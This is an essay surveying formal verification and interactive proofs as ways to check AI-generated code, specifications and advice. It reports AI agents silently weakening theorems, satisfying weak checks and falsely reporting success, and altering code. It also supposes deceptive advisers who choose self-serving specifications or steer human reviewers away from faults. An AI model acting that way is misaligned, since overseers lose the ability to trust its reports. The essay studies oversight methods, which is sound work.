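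The checks gave mathematicians grounds to rely on the theorem before any of them understood the proof. Alpöge's work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge admitting that he presented the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the ideas elsewhere still has to learn them.

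### Proofs for AI-generated code

Mathematicians could check the proof against a short, agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but most new programs have no comparable specification. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, avoid this problem by requiring less than full correctness. In their proposal, *proof-carrying code completions*, the user picks a safety property from a ready-made list, such as "no file path contains two dots in a row", and can reuse it for any number of requests. The AI's code may access files only through a fixed set of functions. Each function has a precondition that enforces the chosen property, and the AI must prove that its code meets the precondition at every call.

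They tried this on one task, asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a function that adds a file name to the path of a user's documents folder. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so an attacker who supplies a name full of them can reach files elsewhere on the machine. GPT-4's ordinary Python version did nothing to prevent this. GPT-4 then wrote a version in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. That version passed verification on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents.

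GPT-4 satisfied the policy by adding a precondition to its function that rules out dangerous names. Any verified program that calls the function must then be proven never to pass such a name, but an unverified program could still pass one. Preconditions that contradict each other make a proof worthless. If a function requires a number that is both above and below zero, for example, no call can meet that requirement, so any code inside the function will pass verification. Kamran and colleagues checked that GPT-4's preconditions did not contradict each other, and read the code to confirm that it performed the task.

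Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, asked for more. They gave nine AI models formal specifications, and each model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. The models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. These were the results in September 2025:

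| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

A company that could afford to run all nine models could have had the success rate in the last column, because the verifier picks out the valid answers. For most other kinds of question that score would be misleading, because a user with nine different answers would not know which to choose. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worst in Lean mostly because their training had covered mathematical proofs more than program verification. They add that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, while the models were shown it only five times per task.

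Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of the solved specifications by hand and found that about 9% were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In almost a quarter of the sample, then, the model had correctly proved something other than what the original task intended.

The models improved quickly even before 2026. On DafnyBench, an older test in which the model is given the program and only has to help with the proof, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in this study. By February 2026, models were writing proofs far longer than any in the benchmark. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof in about four days. The proof shows that one stage of a compiler, the software that translates programs into a form machines can run, preserves the meaning of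 the programs it translates. The compiler's developer had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. The model could imitate that earlier proof, and the developer gave it advice when it got stuck but wrote none of the new proof. The same account warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem without saying so to make it easier to prove, so a person still has to read the theorem.

### A collection of verified security software

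*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using AI agents to build much larger pieces of software at secunet, a German security company. The agents wrote encryption routines, software for secure connections, and a messaging program that runs without an ordinary operating system. They used SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Its verifier, GNATprove, turns a program into proof obligations and passes them to automatic solvers.

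An agent began with a published standard or a description in plain language. It wrote tests, preconditions and postconditions, then the code and its loop invariants. GNATprove reported which obligations it could not prove, often with an input that would make the code fail, and the agent tried again. Philipp first used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. A human supervisor chose between the agent's proposals and gave general advice but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. Philipp abandoned only one attempt, a brief effort to have an agent prove that P does not equal NP, where no check could measure progress.

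In proof-carrying code, the receiver writes the policy. Here, GNATprove supplied the rules against *run-time errors*, such as reading beyond the end of a list or producing a number too large to store. But the agent wrote the specifications of what each program should compute, and a person only reviewed them. If the agent misread a standard, the same mistake could therefore end up in both the code and the specification.

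The collection comes to 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove discharged all 49,280 proof obligations:

| Software | What GNATprove proved | Other checks | Lines | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption library | Hash functions, AES and X25519 compute the specified results; the rest has no run-time errors | Official test cases | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | Connections to strongSwan | 6,700 | 2,039 |
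| TLS 1.3 and messaging program | No run-time errors | Official test cases; connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Reads its input formats correctly; the rest has no run-time errors | Unit tests; use over TLS | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| SSH, for remote logins | No run-time errors | Connections to OpenSSH | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map, a lookup table | Behaves as specified | Unit tests | 1,800 | 5,039 |

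A person wrote the hash map, so the agents' share is 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations. The number of obligations is a poor measure of how trustworthy the software is. The hash map has nearly three obligations per line because its specification describes everything it should do, while the certificate authority has about one for every six lines. For most of the collection, GNATprove proved only that the software would not fail in certain ways while running. In the reconnection example, this would rule out the sum that wraps round to a negative number, but a program that ignored the capacity could still pass.

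Philipp estimates that this method took 20 to 40 times less human work than verification by hand. The estimate comes from a single comparison involving FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. The lower figure of 20 also counts the time spent on review and on building up the agent's instructions.

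Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. A more experienced developer might have been much faster, and neither version came with a proof that it computed the right keys. Still, even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of four, the method would be at least five times cheaper. FrodoKEM, a second encryption method and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees.

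### Two defects that passed every proof

One step of FrodoKEM packs the bits of a message into a row of numbers. The smallest version puts two bits in each number and the larger versions put in more, but the agent's code always used two. GNATprove still proved every check, because packing too few bits causes no run-time error. The official test cases each give an input and the exact output that a correct program must produce. The code passed the test cases for the smallest version, but those for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

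The other defect was in SSH, which people use to log in to distant computers. After an opening exchange, each side computes the keys for the rest of the conversation. The standard prescribes

key = HASH(K, H, X, session identifier),

where K is a secret that both sides share, H is a fingerprint of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that says what the key is for. The agent put X before H. Every obligation passed, and so did the opening exchange, which does not use these keys. But when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation by other people, the first encrypted message came out as nonsense.

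If Philipp had tested the program only against a second copy of itself, both would have made the same swap, computed the same wrong keys, and communicated without error. The test against OpenSSH worked because OpenSSH's developers had read the standard independently. Philipp adds that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

Philipp argues that proof could not have caught either defect. That is true of the proofs in this collection, which for FrodoKEM and SSH covered only run-time errors. Trying to prove the code against a correct specification of the bit packing or the key formula would have failed and revealed the mistake. But if the agent had written that specification from the same misreading of the standard, the proof would have succeeded. Philipp therefore suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form verifiers can use directly.

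Some important properties are difficult to put in a specification. An encryption program can compute every answer correctly and still reveal a secret key through tiny differences in how long it takes. Philipp used two measuring tools to check several of the encryption routines for such differences, and required a clean result for them to pass. The tools detected no leak, but they can't cover every circumstance. The proofs also cover only the source code, and the compiler that translates it for the machine hasn't been proved correct.

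The agent sometimes satisfied a weak check without doing the work and then reported success. Human review caught the first instance, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions, but the behaviour returned in a different form. A completed proof is good evidence only if the supervisor also confirms that it proves what the agent was supposed to prove.

### Proofs about answers other than code

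Programmers also ask AI questions about existing code, such as whether two versions of a program always behave the same way. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, built a system that translates an AI agent's answer into formal logic and checks the reasoning with verification tools. They tried it on 20 questions about whether programs were equivalent. The agent answered eight wrongly, and the check caught six of those.

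If the check also passed all 12 correct answers, a user who relied on passed answers would be wrong 2 times in 14 instead of 8 times in 20. That would be a useful improvement, though far from the near-certainty of a checked Lean proof. Because the test included only eight wrong answers, the true share of wrong answers that the check catches could plausibly be between 35% and 97%. The system also has to translate the agent's prose into logic before checking it, and a mistake in translation could hide a flaw in the original reasoning.

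*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to decisions that must follow published rules. In *proof-carrying output*, an authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate for any input *x* and output *y*, and the output complies if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. For a tax return, *x* would be the taxpayer's signed documents, *y* the tax due, and φ the tax rules. The AI gives the tax due and a proof that this amount follows from the documents, and an independent program checks the proof. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and recommendation systems.

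For a simple tax return, the receiver could evaluate the rule directly, without the proof. The more distinctive part of the proposal is a record of the decision. Before acting, the receiver commits the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time to a ledger that nobody can alter later. The entry is unreadable until an audit, when the receiver reveals its contents. If the electricity company kept such a ledger and a patch caused a blackout, investigators could establish exactly which claim the company had checked before installing the patch, and the company could not substitute a better proof afterwards.

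The method does not cover free-form prose, so it cannot check most advice. It also does not establish that the inputs are genuine or that the rule is correct. If a taxpayer leaves out a second salary, the proof will still be valid for the remaining documents. If the tax authority makes a mistake in turning the law into a formula, every return can pass the check and be wrong in the same way.

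## Whether the specification says what the human wants

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a function that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a function can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A proof that the function meets the specification would be valid even though the function is useless.

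The missing clause has to tie the output to the input. Asking for "the same values" is not enough, because the input 3, 1, 3 could then produce 1, 3. Each value must occur in the output exactly as many times as in the input. The table shows how much difference the wording makes:

| Specification | Outputs allowed for the input 3, 1, 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | The empty list; 5, 8; 1, 3, 3; any other ordered list | Too weak |
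| In order, with the same values | 1, 3; 1, 3, 3; 1, 1, 3; and so on | Too weak |
| In order, with each value as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3 | Correct |
| Each number larger than the last, with each value as often as in the input | None | Too strong |
| If the input is longer than itself, the output is in order | Any list at all | Vacuous |

A specification is *too weak* if it allows a result the person would reject, because a wrong program can then pass. A *vacuous* specification rules out nothing. A specification is *too strong* if it forbids a result the person would accept. A correct program can then fail, which wastes work but is usually less dangerous than passing a wrong one.

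A precondition, by contrast, is dangerous when it is too strong, because the program then doesn't have to handle some inputs that will occur. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an AI-written specification whose precondition was too strong and whose postcondition was too weak. The function swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition required only that a small letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would have passed.

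### A proof moves the trust to the specification

A verifier checks a program against its specification, not against the request behind it. The claimcheck test set includes 182 programs whose formal contracts do not match their English requirements, and all of them pass verification.

Someone who accepts a proof has to trust the specification instead of the program. This is usually an improvement because the specification is easier to check. The correct specification for sorting, for example, fits in one sentence, while a fast sorting program can take dozens of lines. The benefit is smaller if the AI also writes the specification, as Philipp's agents did, because the same misreading of what the human wants can end up in both the specification and the program. A dishonest AI could also deliberately choose a specification that its faulty program meets.

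Misu and colleagues measured how often a verifier accepts a poor specification. Six AI models and two older tools wrote specifications for 782 existing Java methods, and the verifier accepted 14,936 of them. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases the output was the original program with nothing added, which passed because there was nothing to refute. In another 5.6%, the model had altered the code.

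To test the content of the specifications, Misu and colleagues took five correct pairs of input and output for each method and asked the verifier to prove that the specification allowed them. They then changed each output, for example by adding 1 to a number, and asked the verifier to prove that the specification ruled out the changed output. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications passed at least three quarters of both kinds of check.

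The verifier accepted specifications from Houdini, an older tool, most often, but they were among the worst. Houdini proposes conditions from templates and drops those that the verifier refutes. In one benchmark, the verifier accepted its specifications for 94% of the methods, but only 2% of the methods got a specification that passed the further checks. Because the verifier never refutes a precondition, Houdini kept preconditions that contradicted each other.

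Several of the models were old or small, so 35.6% is not the rate for current systems. With only a verifier, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote adequate specifications for 60% of the tasks on one benchmark and 25% on another. When it could also see its scores on checks like these, the figures rose to 75% and 41% on examples it had not seen. The scores are a rough guide, since they matched human judgment on 67 of 100 specifications. The models also worked from finished code, so even a perfect specification would have described what each method did, including any bugs.

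### How much to write down

A request can have two reasonable meanings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while removing every number that repeats gives 1, 3, 4, and only the person who asked knows which is right.

Lahiri describes a range of ways to make such a request precise. The simplest is a test, which gives one input and the expected output. A code contract is a condition that the program checks while it runs, such as "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input". A logical contract can cover every possible input, but needs a verifier. The range ends with complete descriptions in specialised languages, from which a tool can generate a correct program.

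Even a few tests can settle what someone meant. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. If the user wants the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-generated code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. But if all the candidates are based on the same misreading of the request, TiCoder may find no disagreement to ask about.

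Full contracts are harder to judge by eye. Lahiri describes how expert reviewers rated an AI-written contract for the same shared-elements task as "strong". The contract required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Automated tests later revealed that an empty list also satisfies those conditions.

### Running a specification on examples

Automated tests of this kind need examples with known answers and a way to apply the specification to them. Applying it is difficult because specifications are often written in logic that a computer cannot run directly. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) extended Verus, a verifier for Rust, to turn many specifications into programs that accept or reject an example.

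One benchmark has 581 tasks built from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. In each task, an AI reads a problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, and the postcondition must accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Many of the wrong outputs come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. Suppose the problem asks for the leftmost position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero. If the AI forgets "leftmost", its specification will accept 2 and 3 as well as the correct answer, 1.

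In May 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled every example correctly on 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex managed 57.8%. It would have scored 77% if the test had contained only valid inputs and right outputs, so nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should and also something they should not. (Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it accepts nothing wrong, while Lahiri calls it "sound" if it rejects nothing right.)

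Models that can solve a problem may still fail to specify it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When it checked its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong. The examples can miss errors too, and few everyday requests come with a contest's careful wording and hundreds of test cases.

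*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes specifications testable by writing each postcondition in two forms. For sorting, the natural form might be "some rearrangement of the input gives the output". Trying every rearrangement of a ten-item list would take up to 3.6 million attempts. A much faster form compares how often each value occurs in the input and the output. Once someone proves that the two forms always agree, a test of the fast form is also a test of the natural one.

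Wang and colleagues had AI models write such pairs for 3,037 programming problems. When they tried to prove that the forms agreed, they found errors in 31 problems that had passed every test and every AI judge. Even when the forms agree, both can be wrong. Expert reviewers examined 300 of the problems and found errors in 21. Nine of those errors were misunderstandings that both forms shared.

### Asking for the specification twice

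If test cases are scarce, one option is to ask an AI for many specifications and take the most common one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for the task of finding the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or returning −1 if there is no such position. Only five were correct, while eight had the same fault of always allowing −1 as an answer. A vote therefore chose the faulty version, and asking for more specifications would only have made that result more certain.

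Dai and colleagues try to stop the model from repeating its mistake by making it express the request in two different ways:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications.
2. A program cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. Every draft can be expressed in both languages, but its structure is different in each.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
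4. A solver looks for two specifications, one from each language, that it can prove equivalent. If it finds none, the method returns no specification.

Between 44% and 69% of the specifications accepted this way were correct, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 26% to 63% for a vote. "Correct" means the specification accepted every known right output and caught every known faulty program. The method also returned a specification for far fewer tasks, 30% on the easier benchmark and 9% on the harder one, compared with 73% and 49% for the vote.

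Refusing to answer is better than returning a wrong specification, but at least three in ten accepted specifications were still wrong. The specifications in both languages come from the same drafts and the same model, so they can share errors. On the easier benchmark, two wrong specifications had the same meaning 22% of the time when they were in different languages, and 25% of the time when the model wrote both in one ordinary language. On the harder benchmark, the rates were 6% and 10%. Using different languages made shared errors less common, but many remained. The test used small models, and stronger ones should produce better drafts.

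### Translating the specification back into English

Someone who cannot read a formal specification can still read a plain-English description of it. In claimcheck, one AI model sees only the specification and explains what it guarantees, and another compares this explanation with the original request. If the first model saw the request, it would be likely to describe what was requested even where the specification guarantees something else. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the explanation described a result containing everything except the last element, which made the mistake obvious.

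Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the specifications had been reworded without changing their meaning, so that a model could not succeed just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. Depending on the language, claimcheck scored 88% to 93%. A single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%, or 83% to 89% if it also had a list of harmless rewordings.

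Most of the improvement came from accepting more good specifications. In Lean, claimcheck rejected only 88% of the bad ones, while the single model with the list rejected 96%. For software that controls a power grid, the single model might therefore be the better choice. The test may have been easier than real use, because more than half of the bad specifications were negations of a correct one, which are easier to notice than a subtle misunderstanding.

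In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) test a plain-English specification by having an AI agent rebuild the program from it without seeing the original. They tried this on 72 pieces of AI-assisted work at Meta. After some revision of the specifications, the rebuilt programs scored an average of 5.74 out of 6 on a combination of tests and AI judgments. In one case, a developer's own summary did not distinguish failing to read a record from failing to delete it, and the program rebuilt from it confused the two.

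This method is good at finding missing requirements that the agent cannot guess. It would probably miss the fault in the sorting example, because a capable agent told only that the output must be in order would write an ordinary sorting function anyway. It also treats the original program as the standard, so it cannot show that the original did what the developer wanted.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Most advice is about what will happen in the world after someone acts on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend proofs to such cases. Their approach has three parts:

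- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's output would affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One example is an AI that gives medical advice. The world model would describe the human body and the patient's surroundings, and the specification would require an accurate diagnosis and an effective treatment. The verifier would have to approve all advice before it reached the patient.

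Writing the safety specification is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then someone needs a reliable way to find out what it believes. The rule could also replace "harm" with something measurable. This often works until a powerful system starts to optimise the measure, as when the adviser that was asked to reduce the number of blackouts produced a single enormous one.

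### Is there a good enough model of the world?

Critics have focused on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, sufficiently accurate models and data would be very hard to get.

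People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that contains a set of things a person might do, rather than a prediction of what they will do. The verifier would then have to prove that the advice is safe for everything in the set. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, asks how anyone could build such a set for human psychology. A set that is too small will leave out something people really do, but almost no advice about people will pass if the set includes everything they could conceivably do. Another commenter there thinks that much of the plan is too immature to be useful soon, but that AI could already help make software more secure.

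Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is proven safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate ε of 0.1% per step, the formula guarantees at least 90% for a plan of 100 steps but only 37% for one of 1,000. It is useful only if someone can justify the value of ε, which nobody can do for most social questions.

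An AI can be dangerous without an accurate model of the world. It can succeed at a complicated plan by adjusting the plan as events unfold, without a model that predicted them, and its bad medical recommendation can do harm even if it has no accurate model of the body. This answers another reply, that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate enough models are possible. Even if a dangerous AI did have an accurate model of the world, people might be unable to extract or understand it.

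Proponents' strongest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then dispute the assumptions, and operators can watch for signs that they no longer hold. This is an advantage over relying on an engineer's unstated belief that a patch looks fine. But in making this reply, proponents also concede that the guarantee is only as good as the assumptions.

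The proof therefore shows that if the world behaves as the model allows and people carry out the advice as described, the results will be ones the specification permits. It does not show that these conditions hold or that people want the permitted results. For the grid patch, engineers can compare the model with measurements from thousands of past line failures. If the company asks how to end a strike, it may have records of only two or three earlier disputes, with different people and different demands. A proof that the advice will work would then cover only the workers as modeled, and the real workers might behave differently.

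## Questioning a single adviser step by step

The proofs discussed so far arrive complete, and the checker reads them from beginning to end. A checker who can ask the adviser questions can also test some claims that have no known short written proof.

### A proof made of questions

Suppose the electricity company has two network diagrams, each with 30 unnamed substations, and the adviser claims that they show different networks. In other words, no way of pairing the substations in one diagram with those in the other makes all the lines match. There are about 3 × 10^32 ways to pair them. Good software can settle a case of this size, but theorists know of no form of written proof that is short for every pair of different networks. The engineer can test the claim with a coin instead:

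1. The engineer secretly tosses the coin to choose one of the diagrams, redraws it with the substations shuffled at random, and shows the result to the adviser.
2. The adviser has to name the diagram that the engineer redrew.
3. If the adviser is wrong, the engineer rejects the claim. Otherwise they play another round.

If the networks differ, an adviser with enough computing power can always tell which diagram was redrawn. If they are the same, the redrawn diagram is equally likely to have come from either one, so the adviser can only guess. An adviser that falsely claims the networks differ therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds. The engineer has to keep the coin toss secret, because an adviser that knew the result could answer correctly every time even if the networks were the same. If the adviser passes every round, the engineer has excellent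 evidence that the networks differ but may not know where.

This procedure is an *interactive proof*. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) credits the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and to Babai, who gave a similar definition. The *prover*, who argues for the claim, has unlimited time and memory. The *verifier*, who checks the claim, must finish in a reasonable number of steps. Like any good check, the procedure needs both soundness and completeness.

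Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These questions include whether a plan survives every move an opponent could make in a game of limited length. The prover still has to do the computation, so the theorem is useful only if the adviser can find the answer.

### A verifier who makes mistakes

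In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that runs every check correctly. People misread times and compare the wrong rows. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what a person who makes such mistakes can still conclude from questioning an AI. The claim and any records it refers to stay fixed throughout the review. Each round has three steps:

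1. The person draws a check, at least partly at random.
2. The AI supplies the details that the check requires.
3. The person runs the check. If it fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, the evidence for the claim grows.

The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if the rounds run out first. This procedure is a form of consultancy, in which one AI tries to convince a weaker judge of an answer. Here, though, the AI gains nothing by being eloquent, because only passed checks add evidence. The person can also ask for clarification, which uses a round and adds no evidence.

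Two numbers describe how good a check is. If the claim is false, a correctly run check passes it with probability at most *q*. The person runs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. A false claim is sure to fail only if the person runs the check correctly and the check then catches the problem, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The probability that a false claim passes is therefore at most

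q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst about human error, namely that every badly run check passes.

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim below δ, the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ. Suppose a correctly run check catches a false claim half the time, the person runs it correctly 90% of the time, and δ is 5%. Then q̄ is 0.55, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.82, and the threshold is 20. Five passes bring the evidence to only 19.9, so the person needs six, one more than someone who always runs the check correctly.

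This works because the evidence behaves like a gambler's money. If the claim is false, each round multiplies the money by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the money does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because a greater chance would make the average result more than 1.

The argument holds for any adviser, including one that adapts its answers to everything the person has asked so far. The rounds need not be independent, but *q* and *c* must be valid limits in every round, whatever has happened earlier in the conversation.

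A true claim has to get through every round as well. In each one, the AI must give an adequate answer, which an honest AI does with probability at least *a*, and the person must run the check correctly. Over K rounds, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least

(a₁c₁) × (a₂c₂) × … × (a_K c_K).

Every factor is at most 1, so this guarantee can only shrink as the review gets longer. In the example with six passes, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53% chance of acceptance, even if the AI always answers adequately. The actual chance may be higher, because a true claim can pass a badly run check by luck. A rejection therefore does not show that the claim is false.

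A review therefore has a minimum and a maximum useful length. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a correctly run check passes a false claim 20% of the time. The person running the checks starts at 98.5% reliability and gets slightly worse each round. The review must have between 2 and 11 rounds to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and reject a true one at most 20% of the time. If the person is less reliable or the checks are weaker, there may be no length that meets both limits.

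People like to follow up on suspicious answers, but the AI could use its answers to steer them away from the problem. Zhang and colleagues propose making a random check with some fixed probability in each round and letting the person ask whatever they like the rest of the time. The AI sees the question but not how the person chose it. The guarantee comes entirely from the random checks. Good follow-up questions may expose more errors, but they don't count as extra evidence unless someone can establish how often they catch a false claim.

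### A conference schedule with one conflict

Zhang and colleagues apply the method to an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements: ten about whether speakers and rooms are available, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, one about rooms and one about speakers. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the speaker requirement for those two sessions fails whatever the AI answers.

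If this is the only conflict, a random draw misses it 99% of the time, so each pass is very weak evidence. With δ at 5%, even an organiser who never makes a mistake needs 299 passes. Checking all 100 requirements once would take about a third of the work and settle the question. Drawing without repeats would still require 95 checks, only five fewer than checking every requirement.

Human error increases the number of passes needed. If the organiser runs 90% of the checks correctly, it rises to 332. If, in addition, only one question in five is a random draw, it rises to 1,663, and the guaranteed probability of accepting a perfect schedule is practically zero.

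Sampling works much better when a false claim must fail in many places. The table applies the formulas to an organiser who runs 99% of checks correctly and an AI that always answers adequately, with δ again at 5%:

| Share of possible checks that a false claim must fail | Passes needed | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 302 | 5% |
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 25% | 11 | 90% |
| 50% | 5 | 95% |

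Freivalds' test for matrix products belongs in the last row, because at least half of the possible random columns will reveal an error if even one number is wrong. Errors in a schedule or the grid patch aren't guaranteed to show up that often. In the patch, a deceptive adviser can confine a fault to very few of the scenarios the engineer might simulate.

### One large check or five small ones

Splitting a review into small checks can help when a person would probably make a mistake in a single large one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI's claim about the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The reviewer wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. For the same total effort, they can either multiply the tables in full and compare the results or run Freivalds' test five times.

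| Review | Limit on accepting a false claim | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five runs of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

A full multiplication catches every error if the reviewer does it correctly, but the example assumes this happens only 93.8% of the time. A single run of Freivalds' test can miss an error even when done correctly, but the reviewer gets each run right about 99% of the time and does five runs. Five is the only number of runs that meets both targets, because the reviewer would accept too many false claims with four and reject too many true ones with six. Repeating the full multiplication would not help, because it would lower the guarantee for true claims to 88%.

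The human reliability figures come from an assumed formula,

c = f × e^(−ℓ/r),

where *f* rises with effort and expertise, ℓ is the mental load of the check, and *r* is a measure of how well an expert copes with that load. Zhang and colleagues set the load of the full multiplication at 0.20 and the loads of the small checks between 0.010 and 0.014. Nobody measured these values. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10, its limits would be 3.4% and 96.6%, and it would meet both targets with room to spare. The example shows that small checks *can* beat one large check, but gives no idea how often they do.

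### Finding out how reliable the checks are

Even a good experiment on human reviewers might not give a usable value of *c*, because *c* has to hold for every situation the adviser can create. Knowing that people run 99% of checks correctly on average would not be enough. A dishonest adviser could present accurate details so confusingly that the person is likely to misread them. Well-designed software could limit this by showing the records side by side in a fixed format.

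It is also hard to know *q* for the checks that most need a person. People can calculate it when a claim breaks into a complete list of requirements or when they have a randomised test like Freivalds'. In most such cases, a program could run the checks faster and with fewer mistakes. When someone has to judge whether a step in an argument is reasonable, usually nobody knows how often a false claim would pass. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

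The guarantee is also limited to one review of one claim. If the AI revises its answer after a rejection, the new review carries its own chance of error. With δ at 5%, an adviser that submits 20 false claims in a row could have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. A company that lets its adviser keep trying has to set a much lower δ for each attempt or limit the number of attempts.

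The theory also leaves open whether conversation with the AI helps. Freivalds' test needs only the submitted answer, and the conference organiser could look up the entries without the AI. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups of reviewers. The first would check the whole claim at once, the second would run small checks with all the evidence provided in advance, and the third would run the same small checks but ask the AI for the evidence. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether asking questions helps.

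### Tests with AI models as reviewers

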